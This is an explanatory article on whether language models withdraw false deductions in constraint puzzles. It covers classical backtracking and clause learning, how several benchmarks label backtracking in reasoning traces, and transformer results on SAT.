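# Do language models revise earlier deductions when constraints conflict? Reflective reasoning and how it is measured

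## Constraint puzzles, conflicts and backtracking

In AI research, reflective reasoning is a language model's ability to notice that its conclusions so far cannot all be right, find the wrong one, withdraw it and continue from there. When a model works through a puzzle, it writes down intermediate conclusions and builds later ones on them. Some of these conclusions are wrong, and a mistake may stay hidden for many steps, until two of the puzzle's rules can no longer both hold. A model that only deduces forwards cannot go back and correct the mistake.

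Researchers often use puzzles with explicit rules to test whether models revise earlier deductions, because a short program can check each step as well as the answer. Most of the vocabulary comes from computer scientists, who were writing programs that recover from wrong guesses decades before language models existed.

### Variables, domains and constraints

Sudoku, logic grid puzzles, map colouring and logical formulas are all constraint satisfaction problems. *Backtracking Search Algorithms* (van Beek, 2006) defines such a problem as a set of variables, a finite domain of possible values for each variable, and a collection of constraints. Each constraint covers some of the variables and specifies which combinations of values they may take, either as a formula ("X and Z differ") or as a list of the permitted combinations. A solution gives every variable a value from its domain so that all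 the constraints hold, and a problem without a solution is called unsatisfiable.

In Sudoku, the variables are the 81 cells, and the domain of an empty cell is the digits 1 to 9. The 27 constraints require the nine cells in each row, column and three-by-three box to all differ. In graph colouring, the variables are the points of a network, the values are colours, and any two points joined by a line must differ. The familiar case is colouring a map so that neighbouring countries have different colours. *FINEREASON* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tests language models on a version of the logic grid puzzle in which the solver fills a grid with attributes from several categories, such as colours and times. Each attribute must appear exactly once in its category, and every written clue must hold. Turning these clues into constraints that a program can check takes more work than it does for Sudoku.

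In a logical formula, each variable is either true or false. The constraints are usually clauses, such as "A or not B or C", and a clause holds when at least one of its parts does. The problem of finding values that make every clause hold is called satisfiability, or SAT. A formula is also called SAT if some assignment of true and false satisfies it, and UNSAT if none does. A claim of SAT is easier to verify because anyone can plug in the satisfying values, whereas a claim of UNSAT needs an argument that covers every possible assignment.

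### Propagation, assumptions and dead ends

The two basic ways to make progress on such a problem are deduction and search, and Dechter and Frost (1999) note in *Backtracking algorithms for constraint satisfaction problems* that the better algorithms tend to combine them. The deductive part, called propagation, works out what the values already fixed force or forbid elsewhere. For example, a 4 in a Sudoku row removes 4 from the domain of every other cell in that row. If this leaves a cell with a single digit, that digit is forced, and placing it removes digits from the domains of other cells. Correct propagation introduces no new errors, because its results hold in every solution that agrees with the values already in place.

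On many puzzles, propagation stops yielding new deductions before the grid is full. The solver then has to make an assumption by trying a value and marking it as a guess. A wrong assumption eventually leads to a conflict, where the conclusions reached so far cannot all hold under the constraints. The usual sign is a variable with no possible values left.

A dead end is a partial solution that cannot be completed, and it can exist well before any rule is visibly broken. Van Beek's running example is the six-queens problem, in which one queen must be placed in each column of a six-by-six chessboard so that no queen attacks another. If the first queen goes in row 2 and the second in row 5, neither attacks the other, but the second placement is already a mistake because no solution has the second queen in row 5. A solver that doesn't detect this can go on to place three more queens, in rows 3,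 1 and 4, without any attacks, and only then find that the sixth column has no safe square.

### A four-variable example

A smaller problem shows why it matters which variable the solver backtracks to. X may be 1, 2 or 3. Y, Z and W may each be 1 or 2. X, Z and W must all differ, and Y has no constraints. The solver assigns values in the order X, Y, Z, W, trying the lowest value first and checking each new value against those already assigned.

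The solver starts with X=1 and Y=1. Z cannot be 1, because X is, so Z=2. No value is left for W, because X is 1 and Z is 2. The simplest policy is to undo the latest choice that still has an alternative. Z has none, since its only other value clashes with X, so the solver steps back to Y and tries Y=2. The table shows this policy carried through to the end.

| Attempt | X | Y | Z | What happens at W |
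|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | dead end: X has taken 1, Z has taken 2 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | dead end, for the same reason |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 | dead end: Z has taken 1, X has taken 2 |
| 4 | 2 | 2 | 1 | dead end, for the same reason |
| 5 | 3 | 1 | 1 | W=2 completes a solution |

Attempts 2 and 4 are wasted because they change Y, which appears in no constraint, and so could not have given W a value. The first attempt failed because of X. W could not be 1 because X was 1, and it could not be 2 because Z was 2, and Z was 2 only because X was 1. A solver that traces the failure back to X goes straight from the first dead end to X=2 and reaches the dead end of attempt 3. It then goes straight to X=3 and succeeds, after two dead ends instead of four.

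Jumping to the cause avoids only two dead ends here, but the difference grows quickly with the number of irrelevant variables. With ten irrelevant two-valued variables in Y's place, undoing the latest choice first would reach 1,024 dead ends under X=1 and another 1,024 under X=2, while jumping to the cause would still reach only two.

Better propagation would have avoided even those. Once X is 1, Z and W both have only the value 2 left, and they must differ, so the solver can detect the conflict before it turns to Y. A solver that considers Z and W together at the start can deduce that they must take the values 1 and 2, so X has to be 3 and there is no need to guess it. The amount of backtracking therefore depends on how much the solver deduces as well as on the puzzle.

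### From backtracking to clause learning

The policy in the table is depth-first backtracking, also called chronological backtracking because it undoes the most recent choice first. Dechter and Frost trace its first description back more than a century. It needs little memory because it stores only the current partial solution, but its worst-case running time grows exponentially with the number of variables. It is also complete, meaning that it finds a solution if one exists and otherwise proves that none does. *CDCL Solvers*, a chapter of the *Handbook of Satisfiability*, explains that a solver can declare a formula unsatisfiable once both values of the first variable have failed. Similarly, if 3 is removed from the domain of X in the four-variable problem, the first four rows of the table and the values ruled out along the way together prove that no solution exists.

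Backtracking can rediscover the same inconsistency repeatedly, as in attempts 2 and 4, a problem Dechter and Frost call thrashing. Backjumping addresses this when a variable runs out of values by returning to the most recent choice that helped rule out those values, skipping any later choices that played no part.

How much work backjumping saves depends on the version. The earliest, introduced by John Gaschnig in 1979, jumps only when a variable fails on the way forward. It would save no work on the four-variable problem. From W it returns to Z, which did rule out one of W's values, finds no alternative there, and then steps back to Y as plain backtracking would. Conflict-directed backjumping, a later refinement, keeps track of the reasons for each failure. It combines the reasons for W's failure (X and Z) with the reason Z has no alternative (X), which leaves X as the variable to revisit.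 Finding the cause of a conflict can therefore require following several reasons, because the first alone can lead back to the wrong variable.

Backjumping can discard work that is still valid. Ginsberg (1993), in *Dynamic Backtracking*, illustrates this with a solver colouring a map of the United States. The solver colours the states along the Mississippi, then part of the West, ending with Arizona, and then all of the East. When it returns to the West, it gets stuck at Nevada. Plain backtracking would start recolouring New York, which cannot help because the coloured states along the river separate the East from the West. Backjumping correctly returns to Arizona but erases the colouring of the East, which the solver may then have to find again, possibly many times. Ginsberg's method changes Arizona and keeps the colouring of the East.

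Backtracking well requires a record of which deductions depend on which. Stallman and Sussman kept such a record in a program that analysed electrical circuits, described in *Forward Reasoning and Dependency-Directed Backtracking in a System for Computer-Aided Circuit Analysis* (1976; journal version 1977). The program stored each deduced fact with a justification, which listed the earlier facts and the rule that had produced it. When it reached a contradiction, it could follow the justifications back to the underlying assumptions and so reduce the search. They named the technique dependency-directed backtracking.

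Jon Doyle's 1979 truth maintenance system put this bookkeeping in a separate component that other reasoning programs could use. The component tracks which statements currently have support. When an assumption is withdrawn, it also withdraws every statement that depended on that assumption, unless the statement has another justification. In the four-variable problem, withdrawing X=1 would also remove "Z must be 2" but leave Y=1 in place.

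A solver can also keep a record of why it failed after it has dealt with the failure. Van Beek credits Stallman and Sussman with the idea of a nogood, a set of choices that no solution contains. Recording a nogood cannot prevent the dead end that revealed it, but it can prevent later ones. Short nogoods are more useful than long ones. In the six-queens example, recording that rows 2, 5 and 3 cannot go together in the first three columns is correct but nearly useless. Recording that the second queen cannot be in row 5 is far more useful, though this takes more work to establish. Storage is also a problem. Ginsberg points out that a solver that keeps every nogood will typically accumulate a number of them exponential in the size of the problem.

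Clause learning brought these ideas to logical formulas in the 1990s. Marques-Silva and Sakallah (1999), in *GRASP*, started from the premise that conflicts are inevitable during search, and added to ordinary backtracking a procedure that analyses each conflict for its causes. The four-variable problem, written as clauses, shows the mechanism. Let x1, x2 and x3 stand for "X is 1", "X is 2" and "X is 3". Let z stand for "Z is 1" and w for "W is 1", so that when either is false the value is 2. Leaving out Y, and the clauses that keep X to a single value, the formula has these parts:

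- x1 or x2 or x3
- not x1 or not z; not x1 or not w
- not x2 or z; not x2 or w
- z or w; not z or not w

The solver guesses that x1 is true. The second line then makes z and w both false, which breaks the clause "z or w". The solver traces both values back to x1, so it adds the clause "not x1" and undoes the guess. Next it guesses that x2 is true. This makes z and w both true, which breaks "not z or not w", so it adds "not x2". The first clause then requires x3 to be true, and the rest follows easily.

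Each learned clause is a logical consequence of the original formula, so adding it never removes a solution. In a larger problem, the solver might choose Y first and later have to change it for an unrelated reason. Plain backtracking would then try X=1 again under the new value of Y, but the learned clause prevents this. In 2006, van Beek described recording nogoods as standard in SAT solvers but still uncommon in solvers for general constraint problems.

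### How a language model differs

All of these programs keep their current assignments in memory and overwrite them. When one of them retracts X=1, it deletes the value and restores the possibilities it had removed because of it. A typical language model cannot erase what it has written. It writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, choosing each based on all the text so far. If it has written "X is 1, so Z is 2", both statements stay in the text, and it can withdraw them only by writing more, such as "that fails, so X cannot be 1".

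A withdrawal of this kind takes effect only to the extent that later text follows the correction rather than the original line. The model has no table of justifications, so it has to work out from its own prose which statements depended on assumption X, and it can easily drop X while still using something derived from it. It also lacks the guarantee of systematic search. A backtracking program checks its constraints at fixed points and skips a branch only after ruling it out, whereas a model may miss a conflict, report one that isn't there, or stop before trying every possibility.

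A depth-first program discards a failed branch when it backtracks, but a language model's failed attempts stay in its text. The text grows with every dead end, so long searches take a lot of computation. In principle, the model could use the failed attempts for something like clause learning.

A reasoning trace is the text a model writes between the question and its final answer. Reasoning models are trained to write a long trace before they answer. OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1 were early examples. Conventional models lack this training, but they may still write out some steps, especially when the user asks for them. If a conventional model answers immediately, any search has to happen inside the computation that produces each token.

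*LR2Bench* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) includes a short illustrative trace on a four-by-four Sudoku. The model assumes that the top left cell is 2, finds that this puts a second 4 in the third column, then backtracks and changes the cell to 4. The guess was unnecessary. The top row lacked only a 2 and a 4, and the third column already had its 4, so propagation alone would have settled both cells. The model withdrew a value it had marked as a guess from the start and kept every deduction it had made before the guess.

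## What counts as revising an earlier deduction

In the Sudoku trace from *LR2Bench*, the model revised a value it had marked as a guess. Withdrawing something it had written down as established is harder, and a small example shows why. Several published measures of backtracking give both kinds of revision the same label, and some may also count text in which the model revises nothing.

### Four steps of a revision

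Ana, Ben, Cleo and Dev each give one talk, in slots 1 to 4. There are four clues:

1. Ana speaks first.
2. Ben speaks some time after Ana.
3. Cleo speaks immediately after Ben.
4. Dev does not speak last.

Suppose a model misreads clue 2 as "immediately after" and writes that Ben is second. Clue 3 then puts Cleo third, so Dev must be fourth, which violates clue 4. To revise its mistake, the model first has to detect this conflict. It then has to trace the conflict to Ben's placement and withdraw that placement, along with Cleo's and Dev's, which were derived from it. Finally, it has to derive a replacement. Ben and Cleo need adjacent slots, and slots 2 and 3 would leave Dev last, so Ben is third, Cleo fourth and Dev second.

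Each step can fail even when the earlier ones succeed. The model may overlook clue 4 and answer with Dev last. It may detect the conflict but attribute it to Cleo's slot, swap Cleo with Dev, and break clue 3. It may withdraw "Ben is second" but keep using "Cleo is third", the kind of leftover deduction that Doyle's truth maintenance system removes automatically. Or it may clear all three placements and then misread clue 2 the same way again. If the model never recovers, all four failures score zero under exact match (the share of puzzles in which every part of the answer is right). The two tasks in *FINEREASON* come closer to testing the steps separately.

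### Dropping a guess and withdrawing a deduction

If the model had written "let's try Ben second", it would have reached the same conflict and concluded that Ben is not second. That is a valid proof by contradiction, and the word "try" marks the step to return to. If the model has instead written "Ben is second" as a fact, the conflict shows only that an earlier step is wrong. The model then has to reread steps it had no reason to doubt and find the one that doesn't follow from the clues.

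When a conflict appears, the model also has reason to doubt its guesses before its earlier deductions. Suppose it treats "Ben is second" as settled and starts guessing Dev's slot. Putting Dev in slot 3 forces Cleo into slot 4, which is not next to Ben, and putting Dev in slot 4 breaks clue 4. The model has clear grounds to doubt that Ben is second only after both guesses fail. In a larger puzzle, it may reject many correct guesses before then, and each rejection adds a false conclusion that later deductions may rely on.

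Backtracking programs avoid this problem because they propagate constraints correctly, so they only need to withdraw a choice and what followed from it. A language model's deductions are not guaranteed to be correct.

### Which belief to give up

Logicians have a theory of how to choose between conflicting beliefs. In 1985, Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson published conditions for rational belief change, now called the AGM postulates after their initials. As Camargo (2026) explains informally in *Study on Quantitative Dynamic Epistemic Logic for Belief Revision*, an agent revising its beliefs accepts the new information and gives up some old beliefs if they conflict with it. The resulting beliefs are consistent as long as the new one could logically be true.

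That leaves open which old beliefs to give up. Gärdenfors proposed ranking beliefs by importance, an ordering called epistemic entrenchment, which *Paraconsistent Belief Revision* (2024) describes as a guide to this choice. According to *From Doyle to AGM* (2026), the ranking requires any two beliefs to be comparable, which can misrepresent importance that depends on context. *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* (2024) cites the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson's rule that an agent should give up the beliefs with the least explanatory power and informational value, and adds that no single theory of how to choose is generally accepted.

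In a puzzle, clues rank highest because the solver may never give them up, and marked guesses rank lowest because they are dropped first. The theory therefore handles a rejected guess well, but it handles a false deduction badly because it typically assumes that agents are logically omniscient, meaning that they already believe everything that follows from their beliefs. An agent who reasoned perfectly would never have written "Ben is second", since the clues don't imply it. The solver has to drop that conclusion because clue 2 doesn't support it, however much of the solution depends on it. A ranking might suggest where to look first, but the model still has to recheck the derivation.

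### Conflicts from within and from outside

AGM revision starts when new information arrives, but a constraint puzzle gives all the clues at the start, so any conflict comes from the model's own reasoning. *LR2Bench* draws a similar distinction between earlier research, which mostly tested whether models could use explicit feedback to criticise or refine an answer, and its own question of whether models go through the whole process spontaneously. Feedback such as "your answer breaks clue 4" tells the model that there is a conflict and may also help it locate the error.

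Revising after new evidence is different again, because the earlier conclusion may have been reasonable when the model reached it. *AbductionBench* (Salimi, Doagoye Tehrani and colleagues, 2026) tested this with cases of malicious computer activity. Eight models had to name the group responsible while 15 to 25 pieces of evidence arrived over four to six turns. In 78.5% of the 400 episodes, the model named the same group at every turn. Only seven episodes went from a wrong first answer to a right final one, and two went from right to wrong. The smallest model, Qwen-3.5-2B, changed its answer in 48% of its episodes but never reached the right one.

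Salimi and colleagues conclude that models anchor on their first explanation. That seems plausible, but the result is weak evidence about whether models withdraw deductions in a puzzle. The experimenters switched off the models' built-in reasoning, or set it to the minimum for the one model where it couldn't be switched off. Some of the unchanged answers were also correct from the start. Gemini-3.8-Flash was correct at the first turn in 40% of its episodes.

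### Published definitions of backtracking

In *LR2Bench*, Chen and colleagues use the broadest definition, taken from Nguyen and co-authors (2014), who describe reflection as attentive, critical, exploratory and iterative engagement with one's own thoughts and actions and the concepts behind them. This covers all four steps of a revision, but also rereading a deduction and leaving it unchanged. Chen and colleagues don't use the definition to label traces, and all four of their metrics come from the final answer.

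Studies that do label traces usually look for backtracking. *Your thoughts tell who you are* (2025) reproduces a widely used definition from Gandhi and co-authors (2025), under which a model backtracks when it returns to an earlier stage "to explore alternative pathways or correct mistakes". This definition covers trying a second method after the first succeeded as well as withdrawing an error. *Prior Prompt Engineering for Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2025) uses a stricter counting prompt, which requires the model to realise that a path won't work and explicitly go back to try another. This excludes free exploration but still includes abandoned guesses.

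In *CEDAR-GRPO*, Salimi, Parnian and colleagues (2026) separate the two parts of Gandhi's definition. They call exploration among valid alternatives "branchiness" and reserve "backtracking" for cases where the model identifies an error or flaw and changes direction. If a model writes "however" without identifying an error, that doesn't count as backtracking. But their list of phrases that do count includes "Hold on, let me re-read the problem", which a model can write without withdrawing anything.

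*AbductionBench*, from an overlapping group three months later, has a tighter definition. Its judge, a language model that labels each step of a trace, is instructed to treat backtracking and unresolved contradiction as the same event, in which the model being tested makes a claim that turns out to be wrong. The judge records a backtrack if the model notices and corrects itself, and an unresolved contradiction if it never notices. Rejecting a candidate on the evidence counts as neither, because the model wasn't mistaken.

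This pairing includes missed conflicts, which a count of corrections alone leaves out. It has two weaknesses for constraint puzzles. First, the published prompt gives the judge the numbered steps but not the question. If a model places Dev last and never mentions clue 4, no later step contradicts the placement, so the judge has nothing to flag. Second, an unresolved contradiction is labelled at the step containing the bad claim, while a backtrack is labelled at the later step that corrects one. Salimi and colleagues report that unresolved contradictions are the earliest sign of a wrong answer, while backtracking peaks near the middle of the trace. Part of that difference in timing comes from the labelling rule.

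*Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito, 2026) relies more on wording. It studies how easily weaker models can follow a stronger model's reasoning, and treats reversals as one source of difficulty. Its judge looks for cue words such as "Wait", "But", "However" and "Alternatively", as well as abrupt changes of method and corrections of earlier steps. It doesn't count minor arithmetic corrections. Excluding them makes sense for measuring readability, but in a Sudoku a one-digit correction can be the revision that matters.

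Other schemes classify these behaviors differently. *Apriel-Reasoner* (2026) separates verification (checking) from backtracking (changing course after a check fails). *Fantastic Reasoning Behaviors and Where to Find Them* (2025) similarly distinguishes reflection from backtracking, but its keywords for backtracking include "another approach" and "another way", which introduce an alternative and don't indicate whether the first attempt was wrong. In *LogicTrack* (2026), a model trained to backtrack abandons steps that are irrelevant or don't follow from what came before. In one example, it derives an unrelated property and then returns to the main chain, even though none of its conclusions conflict.

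### Six test cases

The talk puzzle can show how these differences play out. Each of these invented traces contains something that might look like revision:

1. Reaffirmation: "Wait, does Ben have to be second? He speaks after Ana, so yes."
2. A rejected guess: "Suppose Ben is second. Then Cleo is third and Dev is last, which clue 4 forbids. So Ben isn't second."
3. Silent overwriting: the model writes "Ben is second, so Cleo is third", and some lines later "Ben is third, Cleo is fourth and Dev is second", without comment.
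4. A complete restart: "I must have gone wrong somewhere. Let me start again from clue 1." The model then solves the puzzle.
5. A contradiction left standing: "Ben is second, so Cleo is third. Dev can't be last, so Dev is second." The final answer gives the correct order anyway.
6. Consequences kept: "Wait, clue 2 doesn't say immediately, so Ben needn't be second. Cleo is third, and Cleo comes straight after Ben, so Ben is second after all."

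The table applies the four steps and three of the published schemes to these cases as literally as their wording allows.

| Case | Four steps | Salimi and colleagues, *AbductionBench* | Salimi and colleagues, *CEDAR-GRPO* | Roytburg and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Reaffirmation | no revision | neither label | unclear, since pausing to reread can count | no, despite the cue word |
| 2. Rejected guess | assumption dropped, no deduction withdrawn | neither label | unclear, since it also fits a separate label for elimination | backtracking |
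| 3. Silent overwriting | conclusion replaced, noticing not visible | unresolved contradiction | not counted | probably backtracking |
| 4. Complete restart | cause never located | backtracking | backtracking | backtracking |
| 5. Contradiction left standing | no revision | unresolved contradiction | not counted | probably not counted |
| 6. Consequences kept | fails at withdrawal | backtracking | backtracking | backtracking |

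Case 2 matters most for constraint puzzles. A model that works by trial and error may reject dozens of guesses without withdrawing a deduction. It would score high on Roytburg and colleagues' rubric and zero on *AbductionBench*.

In case 6, the model takes back the false deduction and then derives it again from a conclusion that depended on it. All three schemes would still count a backtrack, as they would for a successful revision. They would also count the restart in case 4, which solves this small puzzle but in a long one would discard correct deductions along with the false one. *AbductionBench* gives cases 3 and 5 the same label, although the model's written reasoning ends in a consistent solution only in case 3. Counting changed answers, as *First Try Matters* does, would not depend on cue words, but all six cases concern intermediate conclusions.

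Salimi and colleagues print a trace close to case 5 in *AbductionBench*. Gemini-3.8-Flash had to choose between two murder suspects, Homer and Clara. In the last step of its trace, the model writes that it is re-examining Homer's opportunity. It re-examines only Homer, then correctly answers Clara. The judge labelled that last step as backtracking, but the model hadn't admitted any error, so the label doesn't fit the judge's instructions.

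### How reliable the labels are

Roytburg and colleagues give the most detailed check of automatic labels. Two people annotated 60 traces between them, including 20 that both annotated. Their rankings of those 20 by amount of backtracking correlated at 0.91. The researchers then compared the human labels with those of their judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.712 for whether a trace contained any backtracking, but only 0.234 for the exact number of backtracks. This is partly because the annotators themselves found backtracks hard to count. If a model suggests four approaches in a row, for example, that could be four backtracks, one, or none.

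Agreement was lowest on the law school admission questions, which are logic puzzles and so the closest of the three datasets to constraint problems. Kappa there was 0.623 for whether a model backtracked at all and 0.145 for exactly how many times. When the researchers compared the labels from each of three Gemini models with the consensus of the other two, kappa for any backtracking ranged from 0.44 to 0.71, depending on the judge and the dataset. Rankings of the 12 tested models by how much they backtrack were more stable, with correlations between 0.71 and 0.99. Labels like these can support comparisons of how much models backtrack, but not claims about how many times a model revised its reasoning on a given puzzle.

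*Beneath the Surface of Chains-of-Thought* (2026) reports similar agreement for a scheme with eight kinds of reasoning operation. GPT-5 matched the human majority on 64 of 84 passages, with a kappa of 0.715. The passages came only from traces that ended in a correct answer, so the check didn't cover failed revisions that led to wrong answers.

*Fantastic Reasoning Behaviors* reports higher agreement, above 85% between any two of its labelling methods (three language models and the keyword list). But this is raw agreement over three labels, one of which is "others", and the comparison includes no human labels. If two labellers each assigned "others" to 90% of steps at random and split the rest evenly between the other two labels, they would agree on more than 81% of steps.

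There is less evidence about the other two schemes in the table. In *AbductionBench*, Salimi and colleagues reviewed samples of the judge's output and revised the prompts, but they didn't evaluate the judge systematically or report full agreement figures. In *CEDAR-GRPO*, Salimi and colleagues acknowledge that human evaluation would strengthen their conclusions about reasoning quality. They chose not to reward backtracking during training because a model could learn to produce artificial self-corrections. Training on other rewards still raised one model's average from 0.69 to 1.09 backtracks per trace, and without human checks it is hard to tell how many of the added backtracks are real corrections.

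Labels also depend on which text the judge receives. Roytburg and colleagues left out proprietary reasoning models because their providers return only summaries of the reasoning, and a summary may omit a correction. In *AbductionBench*, GPT-5.6-Luna backtracked in 1 of 684 traces. Some of its printed traces look like summaries, which may partly explain the low count.

To check whether a model withdrew everything that rested on a false deduction, an annotator has to know which steps depended on it, so labelling each step separately isn't enough. *ReasoningFlow* (2026) partly addresses this by annotating a trace as a graph, with links between related steps. One person corrected a language model's annotations of 30 traces. The model's original annotations scored 0.909 against the corrected version for labelling the steps and 0.869 for finding and labelling the links, on a scale where 1 is perfect.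 According to the paper, agreement would probably be lower if the person had annotated the traces from scratch.

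## Single-pass deduction and iterative consistency checking

Labelling a trace shows whether a model went back to an earlier conclusion, but not how much that helped. A natural way to measure the benefit is to compare the model with a solver that never goes back. In *LR2Bench*, Chen and colleagues use this contrast to explain why conventional models, which they describe as reasoning in a single pass, did so much worse than reasoning models on logic grid puzzles and Sudoku. On these tasks, o1-preview far outscored GPT-4o. They found that in the logic puzzles GPT-4o broke down individual clues and drew first deductions from them, but didn't check the results against all the clues.

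### The two procedures on a small puzzle

Single-pass deduction can be written as a short algorithm:

1. Take the next clue.
2. Write down everything that follows from it and from the conclusions so far.
3. After the last clue, give the grid as the answer.

Iterative consistency checking adds a test and a way back:

1. Work through the clues as before, but note what each conclusion rests on.
2. Test all the conclusions against all the clues.
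3. If they all hold and the grid is full, give it as the answer.
4. If there is a conflict, follow the notes back from it and recheck each step until one turns out not to follow. Withdraw that step and everything that rests on it, then return to step 1.

Suppose Eva, Finn and Gita play the cello, the flute and the drums, one instrument each. They practise on Monday, Tuesday and Wednesday, one person per day. There are four clues:

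1. Eva and the flautist practise on consecutive days.
2. Gita practises on Tuesday.
3. The cellist practises on Monday.
4. Finn does not play the drums.

Clue 1 doesn't give an order, but a solver could easily read it as putting Eva first. The table shows a single pass that makes this mistake.

| Step | Conclusion | Rests on | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Eva practises the day before the flautist | clue 1, misread | no |
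| 2 | Gita practises on Tuesday | clue 2 | yes |
| 3 | Eva practises on Monday | steps 1 and 2 | no |
| 4 | Gita plays the flute | steps 1, 2 and 3 | yes |
| 5 | Finn practises on Wednesday | steps 2 and 3 | no |
| 6 | Eva plays the cello | clue 3 and step 3 | no |
| 7 | Finn plays the drums | steps 4 and 6 | no |

The grid is now full, and clue 4 contradicts it. The single pass has no instruction for retracting a conclusion, so it gives an answer that breaks clue 4. Checking the grid against clues 1 to 3 would not have revealed the error, because the grid satisfies all three even when clue 1 is read correctly.

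The loop uses its notes to trace the conflict between step 7 and clue 4 back from Finn's drums to Eva's cello, then to Eva's Monday, and finally to step 1. Every later step follows from the ones before it, but clue 1 doesn't support step 1. The loop therefore withdraws step 1 and steps 3 to 7, leaving only Gita's Tuesday.

Step 4 happened to be true, but it no longer has a justification, so the loop has to derive it again. Eva must practise on Monday or Wednesday, and either way the flautist practises on Tuesday, so Gita plays the flute. The cellist practises on Monday, which leaves Wednesday for the drummer. Finn doesn't play the drums, so Finn plays the cello on Monday and Eva plays the drums on Wednesday. This assignment satisfies all four clues.

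A model may notice a conflict without tracing it back to an earlier assumption. Chen and colleagues describe responses that instead kept restating the conflicting facts in similar sentences.

### How errors accumulate

Suppose a puzzle takes 40 deductions, each right with probability 0.98, and errors are independent. The chance that all 40 are right is 0.98^40, or 45%. If checking repairs half the errors, each deduction ends up right with probability 0.99, and the chance that all 40 are right rises to 0.99^40, or 67%. Halving the error rate roughly doubles the number of deductions a solver can complete at a given success rate. With checking, it would complete 80 deductions without error 45% of the time, compared with 20% without checking.

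This calculation leaves out false alarms, in which a check leads the solver to replace a correct deduction with a wrong one. If each deduction is right with probability p, and checking corrects a share r of the wrong deductions but spoils a share f of the right ones, the probability that all n end up right is (p(1 − f) + (1 − p)r)^n.

| Errors repaired | Correct deductions spoiled | Chance that all 40 are right |
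|---|---|---|
| none | none | 45% |
| half | none | 67% |
| half | 1% | 45% |
| 90% | none | 92% |
| 90% | 1% | 62% |

Correct deductions outnumber errors by 49 to 1 here, so spoiling one in a hundred correct deductions adds about as many errors as repairing half the existing ones removes. The harm from a false alarm depends on how the solver responds. If it rechecks the deduction and keeps it, the false alarm only adds time.

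In *Lattice Deduction Transformers*, Davis, Haller and colleagues (2026) measured how much conflict detection helps a small neural network built for puzzles such as Sudoku. The network, which is not a language model, keeps a list of the digits still possible in each cell, and a separate output estimates whether the grid contains a conflict. A version trained without this output could detect a conflict only when a cell had no possible digits left, and it gave wrong grids for 300 of 409 puzzles. The version with the output gave no wrong grids on 30,720 puzzles and ran out of time on 18.

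The detector raised false alarms on grids that were still mostly empty, so the researchers made it less sensitive at test time than in training. An alarm only makes the network restart the puzzle, so false alarms waste computation without corrupting the answer.

The simple calculation also wrongly assumes that errors are independent. In the music puzzle, one misreading produced five false conclusions out of seven. If 40 deductions came in eight groups of five that were always right or wrong together, a single pass would get all of them right 0.98^8, or 85%, of the time. For a given error rate per deduction, clustered errors therefore make a fully correct single pass more likely than the simple calculation suggests.

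Checking is also less effective when a solver misreads a clue, because it may misread the clue the same way again. Davis and colleagues found some overlap in errors even between separate networks. They trained 15 networks on the same 1,000 puzzles, changing only the random seed. On three of the 422,786 test puzzles, two or three networks returned the same wrong grid. Each network gave a wrong answer on at most roughly ten puzzles in a million, so if their errors were independent, the chance of even one such match would have been below 1%. A language model that rereads a clue uses the same weights both times, so its errors probably overlap more.

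The calculation also treats the repair rate as fixed, although a conflict can appear many steps after its cause. In the music puzzle, a chain of four steps led from the misreading to the conflict. In a longer puzzle, the solver has more steps to recheck and more chances to blame the wrong one. The repair rate is therefore likely to fall as puzzles get longer, even though repair matters most for single-pass deduction on long puzzles.

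### What a transformer can do in principle

Most language models are neural networks called decoder-only transformers. In *Can Transformers Reason Logically?*, Pan, Ganesh and colleagues (2024) asked whether such a network could carry out a search with backtracking. They studied 3-SAT, the version of satisfiability in which each clause has three parts. They proved that, for any limits on the numbers of variables and clauses, some decoder-only transformer correctly labels every formula within those limits as SAT or UNSAT. It does so by writing out its guesses, deductions and backtracking steps before the answer.

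The proof constructs the network by hand. It represents each clause and the current partial assignment as lists of 2p numbers, with one position for each variable and one for its negation. Multiplying a clause's list by the assignment's list position by position and summing the results gives the number of parts of the clause that could still be true. If the count is zero, the clause has failed, and if it is one, the remaining part must be true, which is the propagation rule for clauses.

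A transformer can make this comparison for all the clauses at once using attention, which combines information from different places in the text. It then selects its next token according to a list of priorities. For example, it outputs SAT if every clause already holds, and a backtracking token if a clause has failed and there is still a guess to undo.

The network in the theorem always has seven layers, but its width grows with p and its number of parameters with p², so each size limit requires a different network. Theorists call this a non-uniform result. Attention also only approximates the comparisons, and Pan and colleagues note that the resulting errors prevent one fixed set of weights from handling ever larger formulas.

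For a formula with p variables, the number of written steps can reach p × 2^(p+1), or about 42 million for 20 variables. Propagation usually keeps the number far lower. On the formulas the researchers tested, no trace was longer than 8p × 2^(0.08p) tokens, or about 485 for 20 variables.

The researchers turned the proof into a working model for formulas with up to 20 variables and 88 clauses, and it labelled all 102,000 test formulas correctly. To test whether ordinary training would produce the same ability, they then trained models with 70 million and 160 million parameters on sets of 500,000 formulas, each formula paired with a correct trace of guesses, deductions and backtracking. They trained some models on formulas with 6 to 10 variables and others on formulas with 11 to 15.

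On formulas of the sizes used in training, the trained models gave the right label more than 99% of the time, even when the formulas were generated by a different method. Every step of the trace was valid in 86% to 99% of cases, depending on the data, so the models reached some correct labels through faulty reasoning. Accuracy fell sharply on formulas with more variables than those in training.

The theorem proves only that suitable weights exist, not that training will find them. These models didn't learn a procedure that worked at every size, even though every training example demonstrated one. A model trained mostly on ordinary text has few demonstrations this clean to learn from.

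Like a classical solver, the constructed network propagates correctly, so it never has to withdraw a false deduction. The proof therefore doesn't show whether a transformer can recover from an error like the misreading of clue 1.

### Language models on random formulas

*Have Large Language Models Learned to Reason?* (Hazra, Venturato and colleagues, 2025) tests general-purpose models current in early 2025 on 3-SAT. The difficulty of a random 3-SAT formula depends heavily on the number of clauses per variable. Formulas with few clauses per variable almost always have a solution, and those with many almost never do. At around 4.27, the two outcomes are about equally likely, and solvers take longest because their shortcuts stop working.

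The researchers used about 5,000 formulas with at most 10 variables and 1 to 11 clauses per variable. A conventional solver supplied the correct labels. The models received a formula either as lists of numbers or as a menu puzzle, in which each variable is a dish and each clause is a diner. A diner is happy if the order includes at least one dish they like or leaves out at least one they dislike. In the main test, a model had to find an order that made every diner happy or report that there was none.

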